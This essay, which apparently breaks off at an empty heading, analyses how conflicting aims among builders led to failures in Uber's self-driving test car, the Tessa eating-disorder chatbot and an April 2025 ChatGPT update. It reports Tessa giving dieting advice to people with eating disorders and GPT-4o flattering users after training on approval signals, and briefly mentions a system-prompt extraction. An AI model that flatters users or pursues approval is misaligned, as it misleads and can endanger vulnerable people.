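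Their paper is a philosophical argument that draws on earlier research and presents no new data. Most of its examples concern people who label data, test models or advise on rules. The argument applies less directly to builders who want different products, a disagreement that better evidence alone won't settle.

### Recorded and hidden disagreement

A team can disagree without building both sides' views into its product. The housing department's lawyers and product lead can keep arguing about legal advice for a year while the chatbot follows one interim rule. The tenant is at risk when the chatbot already has separate filters enforcing each side's view.

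A useful record would be short, such as: "Product wants the chatbot to explain eviction notices, because callers wait forty minutes. Legal wants it to refuse, because a wrong deadline could cost someone their home. Until 1 March, the chatbot will refuse and pass the question to a housing officer. The head of department will decide then, or earlier if we add a new service." Anyone who later edits the prompt could then see what the rule is for and who has to agree to a change.

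In a hidden disagreement, the lawyers believe the chatbot refuses, the product lead believes it answers, and each can find a document that supports their belief.

A record also needs maintenance. *Using ViewPoints for Inconsistency Management* (Easterbrook and Nuseibeh, 1996) points out that a resolved inconsistency may not stay resolved as the specification changes. *Managing Inconsistencies in an Evolving Specification*, also by Easterbrook and Nuseibeh, proposes explicitly recording relationships so that developers can deal with how later changes affect both resolved and unresolved inconsistencies. For the chatbot, the entry about eviction notices would have to list the prompt, both filters and both tests, so that developers apply the 1 March decision to all five.

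## Uber's self-driving test car, 2018

None of the field studies followed a product from an argument between its builders to a failure in use, but the death of Elaine Herzberg is much better documented. One of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Herzberg, 49, on the night of 18 March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data, and journalists later saw internal emails about how the car should brake.

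The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted a Volvo XC90 with its own driving system, which used cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Because Uber was still developing the system, an operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The operator that night, Rafaela Vasquez, was on her second lap of a fixed test route.

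### The last six seconds

The radar first detected Herzberg when the car was about 350 feet away.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No predicted path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
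| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the system registers an emergency and a one-second pause begins |
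| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | The pause ends; the system plans a gradual slowdown and sounds an alert |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Vasquez takes the steering wheel |

Vasquez had looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. She braked 0.7 seconds after the car hit Herzberg.

The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time its classification of her changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been. As she walked steadily across the road, the software treated her as a series of new objects and predicted that each would stay still or travel along the road.

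Under another rule, the software assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only when they were near a crosswalk, and the nearest one was 380 feet away. It could still predict a crossing from a person's movement, but only while it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian.

Uber's operators, however, were trained to expect people crossing away from a crosswalk. They practised on a closed course with motorised dummies, some of which simulated such people, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met them on the road. So one part of the organisation prepared for something that another part's software left out. That doesn't prove that the two disagreed, since the developers may have expected the operator to handle whatever the unfinished software could not.

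### Five choices about safeguards

Uber called the one-second pause *action suppression*. When the system detected an emergency, it delayed braking for a second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, unless the operator took over first. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical annex to the investigation, records that Uber introduced the pause because its developers worried that false alarms would cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. The pause relied on the operator having already seen the danger and recognised it as real.

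Uber also limited how hard the car could brake. The system could slow the car by at most 7 metres per second squared, although police tests showed that the car could manage about 9 on that road. It could increase this deceleration by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. If braking within these limits couldn't prevent a collision, the system sounded an alert and slowed the car gently rather than braking hard to soften the impact. Any harder braking was up to the operator. Popular Science's *The role of humans in self-driving cars is even more complicated* quotes Uber's early explanation to investigators, that this was "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior".

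Because of the limit on how quickly braking could increase, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach the hardest braking allowed, but it had only 1.2 seconds left when the system registered the emergency. Removing the pause alone would probably not have prevented the collision. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car would still have hit Herzberg at 30 to 35 mph if it had begun braking immediately within both limits.

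A third choice was to switch off Volvo's own collision system whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo's system could warn a driver and brake for pedestrians and cyclists. Volvo and Uber told the NTSB that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals. The brakes also had no mechanism for prioritizing one system's commands over the other's. Disabling Volvo's system made sense only if Uber's software and the operator could together replace it, but Uber's software was less capable in some respects.

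Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with its system switched on. The car slowed enough for her to get clear in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the standard Volvo either missed the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

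The system also gave the operator no alert when the pause began. The NTSB doesn't report a reason. The system's designers evidently assumed that the operator was already watching. An alert at that moment might not have saved Herzberg, since Vasquez looked up about 0.2 seconds later anyway. To give a useful warning, the software would have had to predict Herzberg's path sooner.

Lastly, Uber had gone from two operators in the car to one. Until the autumn of 2017, one operator watched the road while another sat in the passenger seat and noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made the notes easier to enter, and gave both jobs to the driver. It told the NTSB that this let it put more test cars on the road. The company was counting on one person to stay alert alone for hours, and to look away only briefly to tap the tablet.

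Cameras inside the cars might have made up for the missing colleague, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, though they found violations when they did. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken its phone rules and dismissed nine of them. Uber had apparently never checked a recording of Vasquez.

The braking rules, the missing alert and the disabled Volvo system all depended on the operator watching the road, but the staffing change made that less likely.

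### Reports of a conflict over a smooth ride

In November 2018, a year before the NTSB finished its work, Business Insider reported that Uber's self-driving unit was under pressure to impress the company's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi. The report drew on internal documents and interviews with seven current and former employees. It said that the unit's leaders feared Khosrowshahi might close the unit, and that they planned a demonstration ride for around April 2018. Fortune (2018), citing the New York Times, reported that Uber also hoped to launch a self-driving service in Arizona by that December.

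In November 2017 a member of the product team sent engineers a document to request "rider-experience metrics". The document set a limit of one "bad experience" per ride at a big year-end demonstration. Some engineers who had been working on safety problems were appalled, according to Business Insider. One said the priority should be safety, not the user's experience.

A car can give a smoother ride without getting better at recognising hazards. 4brad's *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down*, a commentary on the report, explains that developers can make the car brake for fewer of the things it detects. This reduces needless stops but makes the car more likely to ignore a real hazard.

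Two days after the product document, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake hard or swerve in an emergency. The reason they gave was that such manoeuvres carried a "real-world risk" if the operator didn't take over in time and nearby drivers weren't paying attention. A few weeks later they restored some of the swerving but not the hard braking.

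The NTSB counted 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say how many of these followed a sudden stop, but they show why an engineer might worry about a car that brakes unnecessarily.

Employees nevertheless told Business Insider that emergency braking was switched off partly to impress Khosrowshahi. The two messages were sent two days apart, which suggests that one led to the other but doesn't show it. The employees also disagreed about the cause. Some blamed leaders who wanted the car to look more advanced than it was, while one engineer blamed poor communication, saying that one team might not know that another had disabled a feature.

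The NTSB did not establish any of this, and none of its 19 findings mentions the demonstration ride or the product document. The board's account of why Uber delayed braking also comes from Uber, whose chief of staff for the self-driving unit was in the group that prepared the technical annex. The board's omission of the ride and the document is therefore not evidence that the journalists were wrong.

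When staff at a company meeting asked about the reported infighting, Uber CEO Dara Khosrowshahi said several times that "we have screwed up", according to Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'*.

### The four questions

The builders probably disagreed about the test car's purpose. The product team wanted a comfortable demonstration, while some engineers thought comfort should wait until the car was safe. Business Insider described a product document and an engineers' email that both date from before the crash, so hindsight can't have shaped them. The evidence of the engineers' anger is less certain, because it comes from anonymous interviews after a death for which many people wanted to avoid blame.

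The difference in aims only partly entered separate artefacts. The wish for comfort went into the product document, but the braking software doesn't clearly represent either side, because the engineers defended the change on safety grounds and it may also have made the ride smoother. People at Uber with different aims could all have supported the same braking rule, whereas in the housing department each side built a filter that worked against the other's.

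The artefacts did conflict, most clearly between the braking rules and the staffing rule rather than between comfort and safety. The braking rules depended on an operator who could react at any moment, but the staffing rule left one person alone on a route that Vasquez had already completed 73 times in autonomous mode. The two rules conflicted only when the software recognised a hazard late while the operator was looking away.

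On the available evidence, a gap between safeguards that relied on one another caused the failure. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding in time to prevent the crash, and tests of Volvo's system suggest that it would have avoided Herzberg or hit her much more slowly. It is much less clear that the argument over comfort created the gap. The engineers' reason for limiting emergency manoeuvres, given in their email, would have applied without any demonstration, and Uber had already moved to a single operator before the product document went out.

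### A distracted operator, weak management or an accepted risk

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. Records showed that her account was streaming a television show for the whole drive. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, once for 26.5 seconds continuously. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes.

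This explains why nobody in the car intervened, but not why one person's inattention was enough to kill someone. The NTSB cites research showing that people are very poor at watching for rare failures in automated systems, and that they get worse as the system becomes more reliable. Green argues in *Death By Uber 4* that the board's analysis is at odds with its conclusion. He finds it odd to name the operator as the probable cause and Uber as merely a contributor if long, uneventful supervision inevitably erodes attention. Watching a television show was a serious breach of the rules, but Uber could also have predicted that some operators would stop watching the road.

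The evidence of weak safety management at Uber is strong. The NTSB listed three contributing failures by the company: it assessed safety risks inadequately, oversaw operators ineffectively, and lacked measures against the complacency that automation produces. The NTSB attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The self-driving unit had more than 1,000 staff but no safety division and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations was also its safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management. The board's other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

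Weak management can also explain the mismatched safeguards, even if nobody disagreed about the car's purpose. It can be reasonable for a developer to limit the braking because an operator is in the car, and for a manager to remove the second operator because the tablet is simpler. But someone has to consider the two decisions together, and nobody at Uber had that as their main job.

Managers may also have understood the danger and accepted it. Uber deliberately chose the pause, the braking limits and the single operator, and its training shows that it knew people crossed the street outside crosswalks. Sherman (2018), in *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality*, describes a leaked email warning top management about frequent accidents. A few days before Herzberg's death, a lead safety driver sent the head of the unit a long list of complaints, according to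 Business Insider, and drivers' main grievance was the move to one operator.

This evidence shows that Uber accepted several separate risks, and the lack of formal risk assessment suggests that nobody estimated the combined risk. In a concurring statement, the board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, suggested that the company had also become complacent. He wrote that Uber decided it no longer needed a dedicated observer because testing was going so well.

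Vasquez's distraction best explains why the crash happened that night, and weak management why one lapse could be fatal. The software's inability to recognise a woman with a bicycle also mattered. If the product team's wish for a smooth ride contributed, it probably did so by adding support for a change that engineers already favoured.

### Courts and changes

Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme, as Fortune (2019) reported. In a March 2019 letter quoted by KQED, the prosecutor reviewing the case found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation".

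Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Her lawyers said she had been reading work messages on a company phone while the show played on her own phone, according to Newsday (2023). She had earlier told the NTSB she was using the tablet, but its data did not show this. Her lawyer also blamed Uber for sending her out without a second employee.

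Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then it had reversed most of the choices described above. The software no longer paused before emergency braking, could build up braking force four times as fast, and braked hard even when that could only make a collision less severe. It also kept an object's history when it reclassified the object, and allowed for people crossing outside crosswalks. Uber and Volvo had solved the radar problem by moving Uber's radars to another frequency, and had agreed which system would take priority when both tried to brake.

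Two people again sat in each car. A new camera sounded a chime and notified a supervisor when the person in the driver's seat looked away from the road for several seconds. Uber set up a separate safety department, and any employee could now ask for testing to stop.

In Uber's own simulation using data from the crash, its newer software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. But that software contained other improvements besides the removal of the pause. Uber also told the NTSB that removing the pause had not increased false alarms. By then, however, it was testing at 25 mph instead of 45, so this doesn't show that the engineers' original concern was unfounded.

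In 2020, Uber announced that it was selling its self-driving unit to the start-up Aurora for $4 billion, according to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023). Self-driving taxis have since become common in the Phoenix area, which includes Tempe. Archer (2026) reports in *Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities* that the data show they are safer than human drivers.

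## The Tessa eating-disorder chatbot, 2023

Three organisations were behind Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, whereas Uber made nearly all the decisions about its test car itself. University researchers wrote Tessa's conversations. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, helped fund the research and put Tessa on its website. A company called Cass, formerly X2AI, ran the software. In May 2023 Tessa gave visitors advice on losing weight, which can make an eating disorder worse. The three organisations then turned out to have different ideas of what Tessa was.

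### The scripted programme and its trial

The researchers had already built an online course called Student Bodies, which uses cognitive behavioural therapy to reduce worries about weight and shape. It worked better with a human moderator, but MDedge, a medical news site, reports that moderators spent over 45 minutes with participants, too long for a service meant to reach many people. The team hoped a chatbot could do part of the moderator's job.

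Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022), in *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*, describe how they built Tessa. The programme, Body Positive, had an introduction and eight conversations in a fixed order, for women aged 18 to 30. Tessa was *rule-based*, which means people wrote the replies in advance and rules decided which one to send. If a user asked something the scripts didn't cover, the chatbot replied that it had no good answer and went back to the programme.

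Even prewritten replies could be inappropriate. When the chatbot asked one user for a healthy eating goal, the user answered that they would not eat, and the chatbot congratulated them on their hard work. Seven reviewers read the transcripts every month for six months, and the team rewrote replies that caused problems. In the last 26,305 user comments, they found only minor errors. They advised continuing the reviews even after the programme was finished, because later changes could introduce new faults.

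Tessa also used parts of Cass's general platform, including a crisis module and an algorithm that classified users' messages as positive or negative. Chan and colleagues therefore call Tessa a "hybrid model", and *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that it was never truly rule-based. But the algorithm only helped choose among replies that people had written.

Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues reported a randomised trial of the programme in *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021). They assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to the chatbot (352) or a waiting list (348) and followed them for six months. In the table, *d* is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. A negative value favours the chatbot, and 0.2 is usually considered small.

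| Outcome | After 3 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Concern about weight and shape | d = −0.20 | d = −0.19 |
| Acceptance of thinness as an ideal | No difference | No difference |
| Overall eating-disorder symptoms | d = −0.29 | No significant difference |
| Depression and anxiety | No difference | No difference |
| Odds of not developing an eating disorder, relative to the waiting list | 2.37 (95% interval 1.37 to 4.11) | 2.13 (1.26 to 3.59) |

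These are modest but useful results for a cheap programme. Evelyn Attia, a psychiatrist who advised NEDA on research, told MDedge that a comparison with a waiting list can't show whether the chatbot works better than other kinds of help.

The results are also weak evidence about people who are already ill. While developing the chatbot, the researchers excluded anyone who screened positive for an eating disorder and gave them details of treatment providers and NEDA's helpline. The trial's participants were likewise women at risk, and one of its aims was to find out how many would stay well.

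### What each party thought Tessa was for

NEDA began offering Tessa in February 2022. According to The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023), Tessa was for visitors at risk of eating disorders, not for people who had them. But shortly before the launch, Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist and the trial's lead author, told MDedge that NEDA would offer it to both groups. If so, the plan included people whom the researchers had excluded from their study.

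NEDA's plan to replace its helpline with Tessa made the chatbot's purpose even less clear. KFF Health News' *What Does a Chatbot Know About Eating Disorders?* reports that nearly 70,000 people had used the helpline in the previous year, and some waited six to 11 days for a reply. On 31 March 2023, four days after the helpline staff's vote to unionise was certified, NEDA's board chair told them on a call that the helpline would wind down "with a transition to Tessa", expected around 1 June. NEDA said rising demand and legal liability had made the change necessary, and denied that it was related to the union.

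NEDA publicly denied that Tessa was a replacement for the helpline. A spokesperson said so in May in Vice's *Eating Disorder Helpline Fires Staff, Transitions to Chatbot After Unionization* (2023), and NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, later said that people may have conflated two separate decisions. But NEDA had itself connected the two, on the call and in an email to volunteers. Fitzsimmons-Craft was more consistent. She said in The New York Times' *A Wellness Chatbot Is Offline After Its 'Harmful' Focus on Weight Loss* (2023) that Tessa was "a totally different service" from the helpline.

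Cass's public statements were mostly about how the software worked. Its chief executive, Michiel Rauws, said Tessa kept to specific topics and helped people access care. His description fits either view of Tessa's purpose.

### The upgrade

In 2022 Cass added generative AI, which composes new answers, to its chatbots, including Tessa. Rauws told NPR that this was part of a "systems upgrade" with an "enhanced question and answer feature" (*An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice*, carried by WYSU, 2023). Rauws said NEDA's contract covered the change, but Thompson said that nobody had told NEDA about it and that NEDA would not have approved it.

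NEDA's public statements support Thompson's account. In late May 2023, before the failure, its spokesperson told Vice that Tessa followed "predetermined pathways", though Cass had added the feature months earlier. When the dieting advice came to light, NEDA first said in a statement to Cheddar that someone had hacked the chatbot and that its arrangement with Cass allowed "zero opportunity for generative programming". An attack would have been a natural explanation for anyone who believed that Tessa could send only prewritten replies.

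The researchers seem to have been equally surprised. Fitzsimmons-Craft told Wired that she didn't know how the advice had got into Tessa (*An Eating Disorder Chatbot Is Suspended for Giving Harmful Advice*, 2023). Even Cass's position at the time is unclear. Thompson was quoted in TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice* as saying that Rauws was still trying to work out how "a closed system" had delivered the advice.

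Earlier warnings came in October 2022, when NEDA passed on screenshots in which Tessa divided snacks into healthy and unhealthy ones. The wording was quickly removed. Rauws said it came from Tessa's scripts, while Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that the researchers had written it. The parties apparently had no shared record of what Tessa contained.

Rauws also said that in early 2023 NEDA had reported a generated answer that broke its guidelines. Thompson didn't know which incident Rauws meant. Even if Rauws is right, NEDA could have complained about the answer without knowing how the software had produced it.

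### The advice

Sharon Maxwell, a consultant in recovery from an eating disorder, tried Tessa in late May 2023 after hearing about the helpline. She asked how it supported people with eating disorders, and it suggested healthy eating habits. When she asked for more, it told her how to restrict her food and monitor her weight and body. To test Tessa, the psychologist Alexis Conason told it that she had an eating disorder, and it gave her dieting advice too.

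The same advice might be unremarkable on a general health website, but a focus on losing weight can worsen an eating disorder, and treatment often involves learning to eat without such rules. Rauws pointed out that Tessa had recommended consulting a healthcare provider, but this would do little for someone who came to the site because they were trying to stop dieting.

NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May, less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent it her screenshots. Tessa had received 28,000 messages over the holiday weekend, after having about 5,000 users in the previous 15 months. Cass told The Wall Street Journal that news of the helpline's closure had drawn many people to the site to test the chatbot, so the number of messages doesn't reliably show how many ill people received the advice. But Joanna Kandel, who runs another eating-disorder charity, told The New York Times that its helpline had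 taken calls from people who were very upset by Tessa.

Rauws told the same newspaper that the feature had strayed from its guidelines only 0.1% of the time. At that rate, about 28 of the messages sent that weekend would have received a bad answer. But as with the housing department's tests, a chatbot can score well overall and still fail often on the few questions that matter most, which here were about losing weight.

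### A trial of a different system

In May 2023 NEDA was still telling Vice that Tessa had been tested on 700 women, the number in the trial. By then, Tessa had changed from the version tested.

| | In the trial and development study | On NEDA's website in May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | Written by people in advance | Some composed by AI during the chat |
| Conversation | Eight set topics in a fixed order | Also open questions, including how to lose weight |
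| Users | Young women at risk | Website visitors, including some who said they were ill |
| Checking | Monthly transcript reviews during development | Quick corrections after complaints, by Cass's account |

The trial's results may not apply to the new users, because a programme that helps someone at risk may not suit someone who is ill, even if every word stays the same. The new replies weaken the evidence more. The researchers could read every scripted reply before users saw it and permanently correct any bad ones, but nobody can check in advance every answer that a generative component might produce. Nobody in the trial used that component, so a good average result for the scripts can't show how often it will give harmful advice.

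The trial was still sound evidence for the Body Positive scripts, but it provided no evidence that the upgraded Tessa was safe. Whatever legal duties a change of purpose brings, someone had to decide whether the old tests still applied, and NEDA couldn't because it didn't know about the change.

Continuing the monthly reviews might have revealed the problem. During development, each reviewer read 4,000 to 5,000 lines a month, roughly 3,000 of them from the chatbot. At Rauws's rate of 0.1%, about three of those would have been bad answers. This estimate is rough because users who stay within the programme may never ask the questions that lead to bad answers. Reviewers who knew about the new feature could have asked those questions themselves.

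### Unannounced change or disagreement?

Reddy and Reddy (2025), in *Preventing Another Tessa*, blame weak control over changes, including supplier updates that nobody reviewed properly. They mistakenly describe Tessa as a purely scripted chatbot, but their diagnosis fits Cass's account of the upgrade well. On this reading, nobody disagreed about Tessa's purpose. Cass improved a product it supplied to many customers, limited it to what Rauws called authoritative sources, and did not foresee the effect on one customer's users.

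The answers to the four questions are more mixed. The builders did differ, and NEDA's statements to Vice date from before the failure. On capabilities, though, they differed in what they knew. Cass knew that Tessa could generate answers, but NEDA and the researchers apparently didn't, and there is no sign that they had argued about whether it should. The disagreement over use is closer to a real conflict of purpose, since NEDA's leaders planned to move from the helpline to a programme that its designer considered a different service.

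These views went into separate artefacts. The scripts reflected the researchers' idea of Tessa, Cass built the question-and-answer feature, and NEDA wrote the announcements that sent people to the chatbot. The scripts and the feature conflicted whenever a visitor asked an open question about food or weight, because the scripts were meant to steer the visitor back to the programme and the feature was meant to answer. This boundary condition is not rare on a website about eating disorders.

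The conflict between Tessa's scripts and its AI feature very probably helped cause the dieting advice. Rauws discussed the advice as an AI-generated answer, and the researchers say the original programme contained nothing like it. The quarrel over the helpline at most affected how many people saw the advice. Without the announcement, Tessa would have had fewer visitors that weekend, but it could still have given each of them the same answer.

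An unannounced change by the supplier is therefore the better explanation of how the advice got into Tessa, but it doesn't fully explain why the change went unannounced. NEDA thought its arrangement ruled out generated answers, and Cass thought its contract allowed them. Only the text of the contract could settle whether the wording was vague enough to support both beliefs. If it was, the upgrade went through because neither party had noticed that they disagreed. If the contract was clear, one of them broke it or misread it.

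### After the withdrawal

The helpline closed on 1 June 2023, according to its workers' statement in Tech Workers Coalition's *Chatbots Can’t Care Like We Do* (2023), so NEDA had lost both the helpline and the chatbot within three days. Gizmodo had reported that visitors could still text volunteers at the Crisis Text Line, a separate charity. Thompson told The Wall Street Journal that Tessa would stay offline until NEDA and the researchers had revalidated all its content. The newspaper expected the chatbot to return, but not the helpline staff. In October 2026 the help menu on NEDA's website listed a screening test, a treatment finder and advice for people helping someone else, but no helpline or chatbot.

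Other researchers have continued with scripted chatbots and tested them again after release. Sharp, Marini and colleagues (*Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada*, 2026) surveyed public users of a rule-based chatbot because their earlier results came only from a research setting. Generative chatbots can also be tested in trials. *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms* (Xi, 2026) summarises a trial of one for adults with depression, anxiety or a raised risk of eating disorders. Its users' symptoms improved more than those of people on a waiting list.

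## ChatGPT's flattering update, April 2025

In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT flatter its users. Unlike NEDA with Tessa, OpenAI had no supplier to blame, because it had made the model, the reward signals, the launch tests and the published rules for how its models should behave. It also had a written rule against flattery, and some of its testers had noticed before the update launched that something was wrong.

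The fullest official account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the launch. Researchers use *sycophancy* to mean a model's habit of flattering people or agreeing with them to win their approval. A New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), followed in November. It drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously because they feared for their jobs.

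### Four days in April

The update changed GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained almost at once. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a more worrying exchange. A user said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking out. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

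By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery quickly, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

### How the reward signals combined

To build a chat model, OpenAI starts with a model that has learned from a large body of text, then trains it on examples of good replies. In the next stage, *reinforcement learning*, the model writes replies to a prompt, and training favours those that score highly on several reward signals. These signals include whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe, whether it follows OpenAI's behaviour specification (the Model Spec) and whether users like it.

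The result depends on how much each signal counts. In the simplest arrangement, the total reward R is a weighted sum of the scores r₁ to rₙ:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Suppose a user asks whether to quit a job to publish a first novel, and the model writes a candid reply and a flattering one. The main reward signal scores the candid reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6. Two other signals, which measure users' approval, each score the candid reply 0.3 and the flattering one 0.9. These numbers are invented because OpenAI describes its signals only in general terms.

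| Weights | Candid reply | Flattering reply | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main signal only | 0.800 | 0.600 | Candour |
| Main signal 0.85, one approval signal 0.15 | 0.725 | 0.645 | Candour |
| Main signal 0.70, two approval signals 0.15 each | 0.650 | 0.690 | Flattery |

The main signal's scores for the two replies don't change from row to row. The flattering reply scores higher overall in the last row only because the main signal has less weight there. The problem would appear only when the two approval signals were combined, so an engineer who tried either one alone would miss it.

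OpenAI tests many small adjustments to a model separately, then merges them. The April 2025 update included fresher training data and changes to memory and the use of user feedback, and each had looked beneficial to OpenAI by itself. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that the combined changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

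Thumbs data is useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people rate a reply when they read it, before they know how the advice will turn out. A would-be novelist, for example, may give a flattering reply a thumbs-up and regret it a year later.

GPT-4o had also learned from users' preferences before April. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a Wall Street Journal article, report that OpenAI's shift towards user feedback had significantly raised daily use. The blogger ziyunli, who quotes more of the article, adds that ChatGPT showed people pairs of replies millions of times a day and that OpenAI trained the model on their choices. Early versions that relied heavily on this data did not improve much on internal tests of science or reasoning. Some staff had warned that overusing such data could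 make the model unsafe, but engineers kept relying on it because users liked the results.

The system prompt may also have contributed. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted it, and that it included the instruction to "try to match the user's vibe". Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, said on X that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. OpenAI says its Sunday-night edit to the prompt mitigated much of the harm, so the prompt evidently affected how severe the flattery was. OpenAI still withdrew the model, which suggests that it didn't think a better prompt was enough.

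### What each check was for

OpenAI ran several checks before a launch, and each reflected a different idea of what a good model is.

| Check | What it was meant to establish | Result for the April update | Power over the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations (fixed test sets) | The model is capable and useful | Generally good | Helped select the candidates |
| Safety evaluations | The model resists malicious users and handles topics such as suicide safely | Among the best candidates | Could block it |
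| A/B tests (a small group of users tries the new version) | Users like the model and keep using it | Good | Tipped the decision |
| "Vibe checks" by expert testers | The model has the right character | Slightly "off" | Advisory |
| Model Spec | States how the model should behave | The update broke its rule on flattery | None directly |

OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered deliberate misuse. Flattery is a different danger because it can harm someone who asks an honest question. OpenAI was also developing evaluations of false statements and deception, but it used them more to track progress than to block a release.

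Frontier models also faced another set of checks that could block a launch, under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. A group of senior staff makes recommendations, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI had published a new version ten days before the update, and Georgetown Law notes that it no longer covered mass manipulation. Dropping mass manipulation probably made no difference to the April launch, since a change to a chatbot's personality would hardly have looked like a severe risk.

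The A/B test was a weaker check than it seemed. It measured how often users pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which of two replies they preferred, and how much they used the product. OpenAI had just trained the model on thumbs data. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-ups should do well on a test that counts them, so a good result was poor evidence that the training had gone well.

The Model Spec told models "don't be sycophantic" and compared a good assistant to a firm sounding board, but no launch evaluation measured sycophancy. The rule could affect the launch only through the expert testers, who knew the Model Spec well and judged by feel whether a model followed it.

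### The version called HH

In early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience-measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, a product manager who later became head of ChatGPT, told the Times that this was "controversial at the time". Researchers were used to judging their work by how impressive it was, and some asked why it mattered whether people used it. By April 2025 the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure of success.

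Engineers made many candidate versions of the April update, and OpenAI narrowed them to a handful with the highest intelligence and safety scores. One version, which staff came to call HH, stood out in A/B tests. Four employees told the New York Times that users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily.

HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. The team found that HH did too much to keep conversations going and gave too much praise, a member told the Times, but OpenAI released it.

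Higher return rates can mean that a product is useful, which is how OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, explained the company's interest in them. But some of OpenAI's own researchers had run a month-long study with a team at MIT of 981 people who used ChatGPT daily, and found that the people who used it most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. Lonely or distressed people may simply use ChatGPT more, so the study doesn't show that ChatGPT harmed them, but it does show that a rise in use isn't necessarily a good sign.

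The researchers suggested that ChatGPT encourage people in very long sessions to take a break. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the researchers weren't sure how hard to press the product team, and some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. OpenAI did not act on the idea until months later, after reports of severe effects on some users.

### Two accounts of the warning

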